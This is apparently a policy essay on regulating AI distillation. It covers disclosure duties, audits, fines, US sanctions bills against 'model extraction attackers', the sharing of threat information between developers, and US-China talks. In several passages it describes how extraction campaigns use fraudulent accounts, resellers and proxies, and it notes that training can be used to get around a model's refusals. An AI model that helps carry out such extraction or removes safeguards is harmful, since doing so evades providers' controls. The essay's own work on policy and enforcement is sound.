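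The EU duty could still help with enforcement, because a false statement is easier to prove than an illegal transfer. If a summary named only open-weight models and an inspector found 2 million Claude answers in the training files, the Commission could act on the false summary without working out how the company got them. AB 2013 is weaker here too because it sets no penalty of its own, though Sharron and colleagues discuss possible enforcement through California's general unfair competition law.

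### Audits, licences, insiders and fines

An audit would let a regulator check the disclosures against the data inventory and generation logs. The Commission can already demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and access to their models for evaluation. The US has no federal equivalent, but the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers, according to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

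Auditors should check a company's spending as well as its data. If a developer secretly bought 50 million AI-generated answers of 2,000 tokens each, at $20 per million tokens, it would have paid $2 million, probably to a reseller of accounts. An engineer can delete a log, but a payment of that size is harder to hide from auditors who have the company's bank statements.

A licensing rule would require developers to get permission before training begins. Requiring a licence for all training on AI-generated data would be unworkable, because anyone can fine-tune a model on 1,000 answers for a few dollars. Licensing could work for a small number of projects, such as training on a strong model's outputs about dangerous pathogens. The regulator could make the licence conditional on secure storage and on tests before and after training.

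Employees often know things that an auditor would miss. The EU's general protection for whistleblowers covers breaches of the AI Act. California's SB 53 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks or violations of that law. But it would probably not protect an engineer who reported that her company was using fake accounts to collect a rival's answers about tax law. A new limit on training data would need its own protection for whistleblowers, and perhaps a reward for them. The US securities regulator pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects in large cases.

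Fines have to be large if violations are hard to detect. In the earlier example, a developer saved about $39 million by having a closed model write 800,000 solutions instead of paying people. If it had a 10% chance of getting caught, a fine would have to exceed about $390 million to make the violation unprofitable. At a 50% chance, about $79 million would be enough. The AI Act's 3% cap also applies to most fines on developers of general-purpose models, so a company with a turnover of $1 billion would risk only about $30 million. (A developer with a good open-weight teacher would save much less by cheating and would need less deterring.)

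Regulators could also order a developer to delete the model. The US Federal Trade Commission did this in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app company that had trained facial recognition models on its users' pictures without proper consent. Deletion suits this kind of violation because it takes away what the developer gained. It no longer works once the developer has released the weights, because other people will have copies.

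### From assessment to frozen assets

The U.S. Senate's BLADE Act sets out a sequence for foreign developers. If it became law on January 1, 2027, it would work like this:

1. By June 30, 180 days later, the Commerce Department would finish an assessment of who had carried out model extraction attacks or run networks of fraudulent accounts. It would also look for help from foreign governments, estimate the number of attempts in the previous two calendar years, and examine the strengths and weaknesses of detection methods.
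2. By July 30, 210 days after enactment, it would report to Congress and add the companies it had identified, along with any subsidiaries they own at least half of, to the Entity List. US suppliers need a licence to export to companies on that list.
3. The department would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year.
4. The president would block all property of the identified companies and people that is in the United States or in the hands of a US person. US companies could then no longer deal with them, apart from exceptions such as food and medicine.
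5. The president could waive the export listing or the blocking for a particular company, after certifying to Congress in writing that this was in the national interest and explaining why.

The bill sets no deadline for the public list or the blocking. Its penalties also apply only to "persons of concern", and a reseller in Singapore with no Chinese parent or client directing it might not count as one if it sold accounts but never extracted anything itself.

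The U.S. House of Representatives bill has the same two deadlines but leaves officials much more choice.

| Step | BLADE Act | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Commerce must add every company it identifies | A committee of agencies votes on whether to add them |
| Attacks that lead to a listing or vote | Past and future | Only those after the first assessment |
| Public list | No end date | Online for up to five years |
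| Blocked assets | The president must block them | The president may block them |
| Waiver | Requires a certification to Congress | Unnecessary |

The House bill requires the committee to vote within 210 days only on companies that carried out attacks after the assessment. If the assessment took the full 180 days, the vote would cover just 30 days of conduct. The campaigns that US companies reported in 2026 wouldn't require a vote, though the president could still block the assets of the companies responsible. Huizenga kept this wording when he offered the bill as an amendment to the defence bill in June. It may be a drafting mistake, but it could be useful because it would give companies a chance to stop before the committee considered listing them.

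### Nobody listed for distillation so far

The Commerce Department can add a distiller to the Entity List under existing law. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*, it needs only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted or might act against US national security or foreign policy interests.

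Even so, the department appears to have listed nobody for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no such listing as of mid-October. The department added seven companies in November, including Singapore-based Megaspeed, but it cited the risk that they would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

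The obstacle seems to be political. A committee of US agencies approved blacklisting DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies in 2025, but the administration held off for fear of raising tensions with Beijing, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). Officials based their public case against DeepSeek on its support for China's military and intelligence services.

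This delay is the best argument for the BLADE Act's mandatory approach. Under the bill, the president could still protect DeepSeek with a waiver, but would have to tell Congress and give a reason. The option of a waiver would also preserve some of the leverage that Just Security attributes to discretionary sanctions. The threat of sanctions works only if companies believe it, and Chinese developers have seen an approved listing go unused for at least several months.

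A listing might not change much anyway. The Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military. Eighteen months later, Anthropic counted 3.4 million exchanges by Zhipu in 17 days. The listing didn't stop Zhipu, though Zhipu might have done even more without it. Just Security reports that listed Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks, and that Chinese developers have used data centres in Southeast Asia. New US limits on overseas computing, which The Business Times reported in November, may have partly closed off those data centres. The limits also mean that a listing would now take less away from a company than it once did.

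Blocking a company's assets would hurt it more, but would also hurt others. US cloud companies would have to screen their customers, and US firms that had built products on the blocked company's open-weight models would face difficult legal questions. Just Security recommends general licences and time to wind down existing business. China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals, and the US has little domestic capacity to separate heavy rare earths.

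### What a public accusation should rest on

Neither bill sets a standard of proof for the Attackers List or gives a company the right to respond before the government names it. Maldonado objects that the government would probably rely on AI companies' disclosures rather than independently verified evidence. This could harm innocent organisations and invite legal challenges abroad. She wants Congress to require a public summary of the evidence for each name, even if sources and methods stay classified.

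Both bills would make that harder, because they forbid the government to publish a model owner's confidential information in the list without the owner's express permission. Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore accuse a competitor and then veto publication of the evidence. The rule has a good purpose, since details of how a company detects distillers would help them hide, but Congress could let the government publish the findings while keeping the detection methods confidential. For example, the government could report that payment records and staff logins linked 400 accounts to the accused company, that those accounts made 20 million requests, and that an independent reviewer had checked the links. It wouldn't have to reveal which signals first made the accounts look suspicious.

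The standard of proof matters as much as publication, because "reasonable cause" can leave a lot of doubt. If officials named 20 companies and were 80% sure of each, about four would be innocent. That error rate might be tolerable for a temporary restriction on chip exports, which officials can lift, but it is too high for publicly listing companies as "attackers" or freezing their assets. Before taking either step, officials should at least have to show that the accusation is much more likely true than false, using evidence from outside the accusing company. The accused company should also get a chance to reply, unless a warning would let it move its assets first.

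The assessments would be valuable even if no sanctions followed. Just Security expects the reports to Congress to examine, case by case, how much each Chinese developer relies on distillation. But the BLADE Act requires only an analysis of methods and of the economic and security consequences, so officials could comply without testing how much distillation improved any model.

### Sharing evidence between competitors

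Providers can recognise a network of fraudulent accounts more easily when they compare what they know. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that they were sharing little about distillation because they weren't sure what antitrust law allowed. In Just Security's view, narrow exchanges of security information would probably be legal, but cautious company lawyers will limit them until the government issues clear guidance. Both bills would set up a confidential channel for companies to share information with the Commerce Department, but neither would protect companies that share it with each other.

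In July, Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would create two exemptions, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). The first would let companies share information in good faith if their only purpose was to prevent, investigate or reduce an AI security risk. The second would let them agree to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if they gave written notice first. The attorney general could ask a court to stop any company that abused an exemption.

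The exemption for sharing information is fairly safe if companies exchange data such as stolen card numbers and the addresses of proxy servers. The exemption for coordination is riskier. If three developers agreed to hold back a cheap new model because distillers might copy it, they would reduce distillation but also keep prices up. "Limiting" deployment might also include refusing certain customers. An injunction could end such an agreement but wouldn't compensate a startup that had lost access for a year. The bill's supporters include Google and safety groups such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

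The bill follows the existing exemption for cyber threats in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A stopgap keeps that law in force only until December 11, 2026, and banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

The AI Cyber Defense Act, a bill from October, would have NIST define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards against them. Johnson reports that it would also set up a roundtable of government and industry on using AI to defend critical infrastructure. The bill contains no sanctions, but NIST's work could make sanctions fairer. If every provider recorded accounts, payments and requests in the same way, officials could compare one company's accusation with another's logs. Maldonado also wants NIST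 to write standards for tracing an attack to the people behind it. Voluntary standards are a reasonable start because attack methods change quickly, but a company that ignores the standards shouldn't be able to use its evidence to get a rival sanctioned.

### When a copy becomes a teacher

Suppose a Chinese developer uses false accounts to train model B on answers from model A, a closed US model. The developer then releases B's weights for anyone to use. A startup in Munich that doesn't know about the false accounts trains model C on B's answers.

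| Rule | Has C's developer broken it? | Does good faith help? |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban | Yes, because B's answers are AI-generated | No |
| Access rule, as in the two bills | Almost certainly not | It doesn't need to |
| Capability rule | Only if C gains a listed ability | It could reduce the penalty, but C would still be dangerous |

The two bills cover extraction from closed models, and B is open. An official could argue that the startup extracted A's capabilities through B, but the startup didn't evade A's controls, use false credentials or break A's terms. So the capabilities would keep spreading legally after the first violation. Legislators who wanted to stop this could extend the rule to copies in several ways.

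They could penalise only developers who knew, or should have known, that B was an unlawful copy. US trade secret law treats people who use someone else's secret similarly. It would be hard to decide when a developer should have known. If an accusation from A's owner were enough, any AI company could scare developers away from a rival's open model by publicly accusing the rival of copying. A fairer test would be whether the government had found B to be an unlawful copy and published a summary of the evidence.

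A cutoff date would be clearer. If the government listed B's developer on September 1, training on B would be illegal from that day, and everything made earlier would stay legal. But if the startup had trained C in June, another company could train on C in October and acquire many of the same abilities. Banning C's outputs too would require developers to trace a model's whole ancestry. If every model had five teachers, a developer would have to check 155 models to go back three generations, and few of them would have complete records.

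The government could also ignore ancestry and test the finished model. This suits a capability rule, which doesn't depend on where an ability came from, but not an access rule. Under an access rule, a model can legally be good at programming, and its resemblance to Claude is weak proof of where the skill came from.

The best choice therefore depends on the purpose of the rule. To protect investment, a law could combine the first two approaches and hold liable only developers who trained on B after an official finding. This would leave many copies in use, but most of the damage to A's owner would already have happened when B came out. To prevent dangerous abilities from spreading, regulators should test C and restrict its release if it fails, even if its developer did nothing wrong. They should fine only developers who skipped the test or hid the result.

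A startup that had broken no rule could still suffer if its suppliers stopped dealing with B. Blocking the assets of B's developer might make a US cloud company reluctant to host either B or C. The Treasury would therefore need to state publicly whether people could keep using weights they had already downloaded.

### The talks in Chengdu

The US raised distillation directly with China in 2026. The State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message in April. In July, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, US Commerce Department officials met Chinese regulators in Chengdu and warned that collecting the outputs of leading US models could in some cases amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where the conduct was theft, but they made no concrete commitments. This account of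 China's position comes from a single US official, and China's internet regulator didn't respond to Reuters.

The Chinese offer may be narrower than it sounds. US copyright and trade secret law gives AI companies little or uncertain protection for their models' answers, so China could agree to punish theft and still conclude, even on US legal principles, that most distillation isn't theft. China also has a reason to keep distillation legal. Reuters found that Beijing encourages it to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, though Beijing's documents don't tell companies to distil US models.

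A total ban would have no chance, because developers in both countries depend on AI-generated data. An access rule based on providers' terms would do little better. Anthropic and OpenAI don't offer their services in China, so a Chinese developer can't get access while following their terms. From Beijing's point of view, such a rule would let US companies exclude Chinese ones and then ask the Chinese government to enforce the exclusion. The BLADE Act also protects only US-owned models. China would presumably want the same protection for its own, although this would benefit it less while many of its best models are open.

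A ban on using stolen identities and payment cards would be easier for China to accept, since China and the US already treat this as a crime and some of the victims may be Chinese. The two governments could start with the resellers. US companies would have to give Chinese police evidence about accounts, and might refuse if doing so revealed their detection methods. The ban would not cover distillation through willingly rented accounts, but it would test whether China would follow through on its openness to acting on theft.

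A capability rule is most likely to serve both countries' interests, at least for biological and chemical weapons. Neither government gains if a terrorist group can download a model that helps it start a pandemic. Cyberattack skills would be much harder to include, because both countries want them for their own intelligence services. Military models would probably need an exemption. Maldonado notes that the Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage restrictions that could limit lawful military uses, and that this may push officials to use training to get around a commercial model's refusals.

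Such an agreement could forbid the release of any model that passed a shared test of weapons knowledge, wherever the knowledge came from. Neither country would have to admit past distillation or open its training data to foreign inspectors. Each could download the other's open-weight models and run the test itself, but would have to trust what the other said about models it kept private.
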